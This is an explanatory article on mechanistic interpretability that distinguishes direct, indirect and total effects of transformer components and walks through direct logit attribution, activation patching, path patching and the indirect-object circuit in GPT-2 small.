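# Finding and Interpreting Components That Affect a Language Model's Output Only Through Later Components

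## Direct, indirect and total effects inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. To study a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far, researchers usually take one prediction and look for the parts it depends on. Some parts directly raise or lower the score of the predicted word. Others, called indirect contributors, add almost nothing to that score themselves, but altering them changes the prediction because later parts of the model use their output. A method that measures only each part's direct effect on the score will miss indirect contributors, so researchers need other experiments to find them and separate terms for the different kinds of effect.

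### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block adds its output to the vector at a token's position instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing. Every layer reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, so an early layer's output stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it.

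A component is any unit that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. It may be an attention head, a whole MLP block, a single neuron in that block, or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity that researchers extract with a separately trained network. Much of this research used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines how much weight each position gets. The receiving position supplies a query vector, that position and all earlier ones supply key vectors, and positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The weights add up to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies. Each position supplies a value vector, and the head averages these vectors by weight, multiplies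 the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the receiving position. Heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so nothing at a later token can affect an earlier one.

MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. The ReLU, a simple example of such a function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

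Most current models normalize the vector before each block and once more after the last one. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm is simpler and divides by their root mean square. An unembedding matrix then turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

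In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token vector. The sum is exact as long as the final normalization divides by a fixed number. Each term is that component's own contribution to the logits, and it is small if the component writes in directions the unembedding matrix hardly reads. There are many such directions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another.

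### One prompt, run twice

A standard test case is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The paper measured the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference suits this work because logits are sums and because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

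To find out which components matter, researchers compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has the same grammar but lacks the information needed for the answer. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave the bag to". No name occurs twice, so there is no way to tell whether Alice or Tom receives the bag. Researchers also commonly swap the names so that the right answer changes to the other name.

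Activation patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the model recompute everything that comes after, and record how far the logit difference has moved.

Noising means putting an activation from a corrupted run into a clean run, and denoising is the reverse. Both measure only the effect of information that differs between the two prompts. If both prompts are in English, a head that tracks whether the text is in English will score zero, however much the model depends on it.

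### Total, direct and indirect effect

A patching score does not show how the change reached the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that a patched attention head may have affected the logits directly or through a later component. To separate these cases, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) adopted three definitions from the study of causation in *The Hydra Effect*.

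A component's total effect is the change in the output from replacing its activation and recomputing everything after it. Activation patching measures this effect. The direct effect is the change from making the same replacement while holding every other component at its original value. The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through later components.

In a toy example, component A writes in a direction that the output does not read. A later component, B, reads that direction and computes B = ReLU(A), and the output is 3B. Changing A from 0 to 2 moves B from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 6, so A's total effect is 6. If B is held at 0 while A changes, the output stays at 0, so A's direct effect is 0. Changing B itself from 0 to 2 has a direct effect of 6.

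| Component | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The two total effects add up to 12, although the output changed by only 6. A and B lie on the same path and each total effect counts the whole path, so total effects cannot be read as shares of the change in the output. Direct effects do add up to that change, but A's direct effect is 0, even though the output would not have changed without A. These figures also hold only for this particular change in A. If A had gone from 0 to −2, the ReLU would have returned 0 and all of A's effects would have been 0.

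Component A is an indirect contributor, meaning it has a large total effect but little or no direct effect. In a real transformer, many components must be indirect contributors because of their position. The model predicts "Mary" from the residual stream at the last token, "to". A component's output at the second "John" enters that token's stream, and only an attention head can move it to the stream at "to". Its direct effect on the prediction is therefore zero, as McGrath and colleagues note for all units away from the final position. They also measured both effects at the final position, in a model with 7 billion parameters and on 1,209 prompts about facts. Replacing the output of early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while for very late layers only the direct effect was appreciable. Their units were whole attention and MLP layers, so the result provides little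 evidence about single heads or neurons.

Component A can change component B, and B can affect the output, while A has no total effect on the output. These two links alone therefore don't make A an indirect contributor. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy: a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so the boulder has no total effect on survival.

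Researchers often compute the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. One could also measure it separately, by leaving A at its old value and giving B the value it would have had if A had changed. Both methods give 6 in the toy case. They agree whenever the output is a sum of separate terms, as the logits are once the normalization scale is fixed, but they can disagree elsewhere. In an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect measured separately is also zero. But the patient still recovers when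 given the drug, so the total effect is not zero, and subtraction attributes all of it to the indirect effect.

### The routes an indirect effect can take

Suppose a later head copies a name to the end of the store prompt. An earlier component can influence that head in three ways. If it writes at the final position, "to", it can change the head's query and shift the head's attention from John to Mary. If it writes at the position of one of the names, it can change that position's key, making it a better or worse match for the query. It can also change the value there, so that the head attends to the same position but copies different information.

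Elhage and colleagues treat the value route as the simplest. Two heads linked by it behave like a single "virtual" head whose matrix is the product of the two originals, and multiplying out that product shows its effect on the logits. The query and key routes can't be reduced to a matrix product in this way because they change the attention weights. The best-known example of the key route is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that writes each token's identity into the next position, where it becomes part of the induction head's key. The earlier head doesn't need to promote any word itself for the pair to work.

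The toy case is an example of the MLP route. A component writes in a direction that a neuron reads, which changes the neuron's activation. The neuron then writes its own output, which may point in an entirely different direction. Because the neuron is nonlinear, the size of the effect depends on the neuron's other inputs.

A component can also affect the output through normalization. If it writes a long vector to the residual stream, the next normalization divides by a larger number, which shrinks everything else in the stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, which has no later block to act through. Its output vector is unusually long, but its effects vary less from logit to logit than those of any other neuron in the model. Raising its activation greatly increased the scale of the final LayerNorm and flattened the token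 probabilities, but left the ranking of the tokens largely unchanged.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested this route by switching off such neurons twice, once with the LayerNorm denominator free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing made no significant difference for 100 randomly selected neurons. It made a large difference for six selected "entropy neurons", and for some of them only a small fraction of the total effect remained. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) switched off three such neurons in versions of GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm, and the loss (the usual measure of prediction error) hardly changed. But in the original model, switching them off also changed the loss by only 0.1%, while the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) changed by more than 3%, so the test with the frozen denominator is stronger evidence.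 At the final LayerNorm, this route mainly affects confidence. Dividing the whole stream by a larger number brings the logits of Mary and John closer together, but does not by itself put John ahead.

### "Direct" depends on the units

Pearl defines a direct effect as one that other variables in the causal model do not mediate, so which effects are direct depends on which variables the researcher includes. McGrath and colleagues include both attention layers and MLP layers, so they count an effect that runs through an MLP as indirect. Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads, so they count a path from a head to the logits as direct even if it runs through MLPs, as long as it avoids other heads. If A in the toy case is a head and B is an MLP neuron, A's direct effect is 0 by McGrath's convention and 6 by Wang's.

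Normalization causes a smaller version of the same problem. McGrath and colleagues hold the final normalization scale fixed when they compute a direct effect, as does *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* swaps a component's output just before the final normalization and lets the normalization run as usual, so the direct effect includes any change in scale. An entropy neuron's effect would look mostly indirect with the scale fixed and entirely direct with the second method. A claim that a head "has no direct effect" therefore means little unless the reader knows which units count as later components.

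### Two meanings of "indirect"

The word "indirect" has a second meaning in this literature, taken from causal mediation analysis, which studies how a treatment affects an outcome through intermediate variables. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias. Their treatment was an edit to the prompt, such as replacing "nurse" with "man". After "The nurse said that", one GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%; after "The man said that", it gave them 31.5% and 2.4%. To see how much of this shift passes through a given neuron, they kept the original prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes on the edited one. The resulting change in the output is the natural indirect effect.

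This is activation patching, and it measures an indirect effect of the input, which reaches the output through the neuron. The effect counts as indirect even if the neuron writes straight to the logits. In the toy case, if A is the input, the natural indirect effect through B is 6, even though B's entire effect on the output is direct in the component sense. Mueller uses the term this way when he calls the change after patching a component its "indirect effect", which is not the same as the component's influence on later components. Mediation analysis also defines the direct effect differently, as the part of the edit's influence that bypasses the neuron. A transformer always has such a bypass because the residual stream carries information past every component.

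Even within mediation analysis, the term "natural indirect effect" is used for two different quantities. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Pearl defines it with the treatment held at its baseline, which for a language model means denoising. Other authors call that quantity the pure indirect effect and use "natural" for the version with the treatment applied, which means noising. The two differ by an interaction term, the part of a patching result that depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

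## Spotting what direct attribution misses

Direct logit attribution is the quickest way to look for the components behind a prediction, but it estimates only their direct effects. Researchers look for the indirect contributors it misses by comparing each component's direct effect with its total effect.

### How direct logit attribution works

In the store prompt, each component adds a vector c to the residual stream at the last token, "to". The unembedding matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, including u_Mary and u_John. If the final normalization divides the stream by s on this run, the component's contribution to the logit difference is

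c · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the dot product is 15 and s is 10, the component scores 1.5, so its output raises Mary's logit by 1.5 relative to John's. The other normalization steps, such as subtracting the mean, are linear, so researchers can build them into the unembedding vectors beforehand.

Questions with more than two possible answers need a different baseline. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They took each component's contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to all four letters' logits. A component that raises all four logits equally therefore scores zero, even if it helps the model answer with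 a letter rather than another word.

With s fixed, the scores approximately add up to the correct token's logit, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) notes. The method also takes little compute, because one run of the model gives the scores of all components, with no second prompt and no change to any activation. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) reports that scoring the 64 attention and MLP blocks of a model with 8 billion parameters took about 10 seconds for one pair of texts, while patching all 64 took about 30 minutes.

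The scores can be positive or negative and largely cancel, so a component's share of a prediction depends on which total it is divided by. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and scored its 46,080 smallest units, which are individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels. The top 53 units were enough to reach 90% of the net total in a typical prediction, but it took 11,974 to reach 90% of the sum of the positive scores.

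Fixing s also introduces an error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured it by subtracting each attention head's output from the final residual stream, recomputing the normalization scale, and comparing the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's score. Over 1,000 sequences in GPT-2 small, the average gap was 49% of the average logit change. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the gap was zero.

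*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by their direct scores but does not assume that these scores add up to the effect of an intervention, because the final normalization and later interactions can be nonlinear.

### Plotting direct against total effects

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a logit difference to measure.
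2. Run the model on both prompts. Subtract each component's direct score on the corrupted prompt from its score on the clean one, using the clean run's s for both. The result estimates the direct effect.
3. Patch each component's corrupted activation into the clean run to measure its total effect.
4. Plot each component as a point, with its direct effect on the horizontal axis and its total effect on the vertical axis.

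The subtraction in step 2 matters because a score from a single prompt includes whatever the component writes on both prompts, and patching doesn't measure that shared part. Without the subtraction, a component that always favors "Mary" would seem to have a large direct effect and no total effect.

It also matters to measure the logit difference instead of the raw logit. Oskin points out that removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization makes all logits grow together. In the original GPT-2, the effect of removal on the raw logit even had the opposite sign from what the scores predicted. Subtracting the strongest competitor's logit cancels the shared shift.

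Points on the plot's diagonal have equal total and direct effects. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is its indirect effect, the total effect minus the direct effect. The table gives made-up values for each region.

| Region | Direct effect | Total effect | Indirect effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the diagonal | 2 | 2 | 0 | The component acts directly, or its indirect routes cancel out |
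| Large total, little direct | 0 | 2 | 2 | The component is an indirect contributor |
| Large direct, small total | 2 | 0 | −2 | Later components erase its output or compensate for its loss, or an indirect route opposes the direct one |
| Opposite signs | 1 | −1 | −2 | An opposing indirect route outweighs the direct one |
| Near the origin | 0 | 0 | 0 | The component doesn't matter for this pair of prompts, or its routes cancel out |

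The MLP block in the last layer is a useful check because no component comes after it, so its direct and total effects must agree apart from the normalization. If its point lies far from the diagonal, the two axes are probably not measuring the same change.

Step 3 takes the most compute because it needs a separate run for each component. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so its heads and MLP blocks come to 5,200 components at the final token alone. Earlier tokens add thousands more components, all with zero direct effect, so any of these that affect the output lie on the vertical axis of the plot.

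### Large total effect, little direct effect

Lieberum and colleagues used direct scores to decide which of Chinchilla's components to patch. They averaged the scores over 128 exam questions from MMLU and found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of all positive direct effects. They then patched each component with its activation from a question that had a different answer, and found that the total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat".

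Head 18 in layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It attends from the final token to the text of the correct answer. Changing its output only in the input to certain later heads shifted those heads' attention to a different letter. These later heads copy the letter they attend to into the prediction. Head 18 therefore acts mainly by changing their queries, and its output does little to raise the letter's logit directly.

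The plot showed this head only because its direct effect was large enough to put it among the 45, and it could not show anything at earlier tokens. For instance, the heads that copy the letter depend on many MLP blocks that write the letter's identity into the stream at the letter's position. Those blocks have no direct effect on the prediction, and the team found them only by working backwards from the heads.

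Many components fall between the diagonal and the vertical axis. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They measured the probability of valid end years minus the probability of invalid ones. They gave individual MLP blocks an input in which the war began in a year ending in 01, and let the change reach the output either directly or only through later MLP blocks.

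| MLP block | Drop through the direct route | Drop through later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The layer 11 block is the last, so it can affect the output only directly. The direct share of a block's effect rises with depth. A ranking by direct effect would therefore place the layer 8 block well below the layer 10 block, even though the layer 8 block's indirect effect is more than twice as large.

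Oskin found a similar bias towards late layers when measuring much smaller units. The later half of the model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-scoring units changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. The bias did not always appear in models trained by other people. Oskin lists as a limitation that a component that acts only by changing what a later one computes "never enters the ranking". The experiment removed only units with high direct scores, so it probably understates the importance of early layers.

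Another of Oskin's experiments shows how much the top of the ranking leaves out. Oskin kept a few units at the final position and set all others there to zero. With only the eight highest-scoring units, the model produced the same word in just 7% of cases. A search that also added units feeding into the high scorers found sets that preserved the word, with a median size of eight. The search used the known answer at every step, so it shows that such small sets exist but not that they can be predicted in advance. It may also miss other sets because it began with the high scorers and the units feeding into them.

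Nadaf found the widest disagreement between direct attribution and patching in a study of two reward models, which rate the quality of a response instead of predicting a word. Direct attribution works the same way in these models, except that it uses the direction that raises the rating instead of the unembedding vectors. In one model, the MLP blocks of the last three layers had the highest direct scores for a pair of responses (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), but the first two MLP blocks and the first attention block had the largest patching effects (30.3, 11.5 and 6.1). Across all 64 blocks and three pairs of responses, the rank correlation between the sizes of the two effects averaged −0.26. In the other model, it averaged −0.03.

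These correlations are weak evidence about indirect effects because each comes from a single pair of responses. Nadaf also patched each block at every token but computed direct scores only at the last token, so patching an early block replaced information about the whole text. The late MLP blocks had patching effects near zero, which Nadaf attributes to parallel paths compensating for them. But that can't be true of the last MLP block, since no later component can compensate for it. It had the highest direct score and should have been close to the diagonal. One possible reason it wasn't is that its score included output that was the same for both responses, which patching would not detect.

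### Large direct effect, small total effect

In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong. They did not test this, and noted that the gap could also come from mixing activations from two prompts or from fixing the normalization scale.

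One known cause of such gaps is erasure, in which a later component reads an earlier one's output and writes the negative of that output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that models do this to free space in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output was present in the stream using the projection ratio (a · b) / (b · b), where a is the residual stream and b is the head's output. The ratio is 1 when the stream contains all of the head's output and 0 when it contains none.

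On 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed close to 1 from when the head wrote its output through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output in the median case. To test whether they were responding to the first head, the team subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading the first head's output.

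Direct attribution counts a head's output and the later removal of that output as two separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues compared the two contributions for the model's two most likely next words at each position in 30 texts. The first head's scores had a correlation of −0.70 with the scores of the part of the later heads' output that erased the first head's output. On average, the erasing part canceled about 61% of the first head's score. In terms of the plot, the first head has a direct effect and an opposing indirect effect that runs through the erasing heads. The erasing heads also receive large scores, although much of what they do is remove what another head wrote.

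The team then built prompts on which direct attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first head gets a high score because its output happens to point towards "bottom". But the score hardly changed when the team replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the words about the cupboard. For comparison, the team ran the same test on the heads with the highest direct scores on these prompts, and their scores changed strongly.

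Subtracting the score on a second prompt would have exposed this error, because the head scores about the same whatever the text. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so their evidence shows that erasure can make direct attribution misleading, but not how often this happens.

Compensation can produce the same point on the plot. After a researcher removes a component, the remaining ones may change what they compute and make up for the loss, as backup heads do when they replace a missing head's output. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring units, the predicted word's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their scores. Oskin attributes the shortfall to this kind of compensation.

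The two causes call for different conclusions. Erasure happens in the normal run, so a small total effect correctly shows that the component's output hardly matters to the model's final output. Compensation happens only because of the intervention, so a component can have a small total effect even if it strongly affects the model's output in the normal run. Measuring the projection ratio on an unmodified run can help distinguish the two, because the ratio falls under erasure but not when other components would compensate only after an intervention.

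### Opposite signs

A component can have a positive direct effect but a negative total effect if it raises the right answer's logit directly while also activating a later component that lowers it by more. This combination can also be a sign of a measurement problem. When Lieberum and colleagues split their results by correct answer, nearly all of the 45 components had negative total effects on questions where the answer was B, and the team did not know why. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them would have an opposing indirect effect for only one letter.

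The effects also varied widely from question to question. One head had a median total effect of zero but a considerable effect on some questions. The team had planned to drop components with small total effects from its list but kept them for these reasons. A plot of averages can therefore misplace a component for many individual prompts, so it is safer to plot each type of prompt separately and show the spread.

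### Rankings by total effect have limits too

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, concluded that direct logit attribution is a poor way to find circuits. They studied a transformer that receives data points and writes a formula that fits them. For formulas containing a sine, a search over whole sets of components found circuits of 52 and 57 components that preserved the model's behavior. The team also ranked the components one by one and restored them in that order to a model in which all of them had been replaced by their average activations. Performance did not improve over the first 50 components, and it took almost all of them to reach the required level.

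However, the paper uses the term "direct logit attribution" for a different method from the one described above. The team patched each component and measured the change in the logit, which gives a total effect. The components were also in the model's encoder, whose output can reach the logits only through a separate decoder, so none of them had a direct effect to measure. The result shows that ranking components one at a time, even by total effect, can fail to pick out a small set that works together, because each component may matter only when the others are present. Since the team measured no direct effects, the result is not evidence against projecting outputs onto unembedding vectors.

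### When direct attribution is enough

Direct attribution works well for measuring what a component contributes directly to the answer, especially late in the model. Hanna and colleagues tested this in the layer 10 MLP of GPT-2 small. They multiplied the outputs of its most important neurons by the unembedding matrix (the logit lens) to see which years each neuron favored. They then measured the same direct effects by patching only the path from the neurons to the logits, with normalization running as usual. For the top three neurons separately and the top ten together, both methods gave the same pattern of favored years and differed only in magnitude.

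This is compatible with the 49% error that *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found in the same model. That figure is the error in the size of effects on one logit, averaged over all heads and ordinary text, while Hanna and colleagues compared patterns across many years for a few neurons. Direct scores can therefore show which answers a component favors even when they are too inaccurate to show by how much.

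Patching experiments can also identify the last stage of a circuit. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of all 45 of their components with those from a question with a different answer, and Chinchilla recovered most of its performance on that other question. Earlier components had already computed the answer in the run that supplied these activations. The experiment therefore showed that the 45 components were enough to deliver the answer, but did not test whether they could have computed it without the earlier ones.

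## Tracing backwards with path patching

A plot of direct against total effects can show that a component acts indirectly, but not which later components carry its effect. Path patching finds them with a form of activation patching in which the change can travel only along chosen routes from one component, the sender, to one or more later ones, the receivers. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the indirect object circuit. They started at the logits, found the heads that affect them directly, made those heads the new receivers, and repeated the search one step further back.

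### The four runs

Path patching takes a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender and a set of receivers. A receiver can be the logits or one input of an attention head. The model then runs four times:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its clean value, but let the MLP blocks and the normalization recompute. Record the value that each receiver would now take.
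4. Run the clean prompt once more. Replace only the receivers' values with the recorded ones, let everything after them recompute, and measure how far the logit difference has moved from the clean run.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. When the receiver is the logits, the third run already gives the sender's direct effect. When the receiver is a head, the fourth run gives the sender's effect on the output through that head.

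In the earlier toy case, where B = ReLU(A) and the output is 3B, changing A from 0 to 2 has no direct effect on the output. With B as the receiver, we record its new value, 2, in the third run. Setting B to 2 in the fourth run gives an output of 6.

### Choices that affect the result

Unlike ordinary activation patching, path patching freezes the other heads. This blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head, so a high score means that the two heads are linked without another head in between.

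Letting the MLP blocks recompute keeps the graph small, because a link between two heads can then pass through any number of them. It also suits a task that depends on moving names between positions. But this means Wang and colleagues' circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. For the greater-than task, where MLP blocks do much of the computation, Hanna and colleagues made them senders and receivers too.

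A head's query, key and value can each be a separate receiver. Testing them separately triples the work but shows whether a sender changes where the head attends or what it copies. It can also reveal effects that would otherwise cancel out. For example, two heads in the indirect object circuit help the right answer through the values of certain later heads and hurt it through those later heads' keys.

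The corrupted prompt determines what information the search can follow. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) compared two kinds of corruption on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. Adding random noise to the number's embedding before it reached one head in layer 5 cut the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, while swapping in a different number cut it only to 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognize that the token is a number, and only the noise removed that information. To find which heads use the number's value, researchers should therefore swap numbers. Swaps also keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

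The logit difference is a good metric when there is one right and one wrong answer. It should be averaged over prompts in which each name takes both roles, because models give some names higher logits regardless of the sentence. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook on this circuit, notes that the bias of GPT-2 small's final normalization alone raises John's logit by 1 relative to Mary's. But in an average, gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend metrics that avoid this cancellation, such as the average KL divergence, which measures how far the whole next-word distribution has shifted. However, KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the two names.

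Finally, a researcher can patch the sender at one token position or at all of them. Patching all positions doesn't require guessing where the information is, but it combines the effects of what the sender does at different tokens. Patching one position requires prompts whose tokens line up, so Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are a single token long.

### The indirect object circuit, from the logits back

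The example prompt is again "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones. The notation 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at 0.

**Logits.** Wang and colleagues took the logits as receiver and each head at the final "to" as sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference. They call these three name mover heads, because they attend to a name and copy it. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test the copying separately from the attention, the team passed the vector at each name's position through a head's output-value matrix and the unembedding matrix. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average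 head. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to names, but lower those names' logits.

To find out why the name movers attend to Mary more than to John, the team took their queries at "to" as receivers. Patching any of four senders, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, significantly lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first "John". The team called them S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the sentence's subject (S).

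The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Path patching into their values at that position found four more heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first and are called duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "and", the token after the first "John", which is the attention pattern of induction heads. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, with similar but blurrier patterns.

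To find the earlier heads that the induction heads rely on, the team used the induction heads' keys at "and" as receivers. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 stood out, and both attend mainly to the previous token. Tests on repeated sequences of random tokens supported the heads' roles outside the task. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to duplicates. However, head 0.10 failed the duplicate test.

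The paper mostly shows the path effects in charts, but it also lists the results of removing whole groups of heads from the isolated circuit. Removing a head here means replacing its activation with the average over the three-name prompts. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in this list, although the paper's main text implies about 3.1.

| Head type | Heads | Active at | Receiver that led to them | Logit difference without the group |
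|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Logits | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Logits | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Logits, with name movers removed | Not listed alone |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Name movers' queries | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.60 |
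| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Induction heads' keys | 1.31 |

Half of the 26 heads are indirect contributors. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads act at positions before the last token, so their direct effect from those positions on the model's next-token prediction is exactly zero. The four S-inhibition heads write at the last token, but they matter because they change the name movers' queries. A search by direct attribution would have found the name movers and negative name movers but missed the heads that determine which name gets copied.

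Removing any of the four indirect groups hurt the circuit more than removing the name movers. *Detection Without Suppression*, a study of how this circuit forms during training, reports a similar imbalance from ablating heads, with the S-inhibition heads ending up contributing 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. Such ratios overstate the gap, because other heads can replace the name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight backup name movers, which had contributed little before, compensated for most of the loss.

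### How complete the circuit is

With every head outside the circuit removed, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this result is weaker evidence for the circuit than it seems. The team then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random sets of heads or whole head types produced only small gaps between the two, but a greedy search found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The full model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

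The circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The team noted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

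Variengien, a co-author of the paper, later ran a stricter test that fixed the connections as well as the heads. Inputs could reach the output only along the circuit's paths, which were distinguished by query, key, value and position. All other paths received a sentence with random names. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about half its original value, and varied greatly between prompts. The two tests also replaced activations in different ways, so missing connections are not the only cause of the drop from 87% to 50%.

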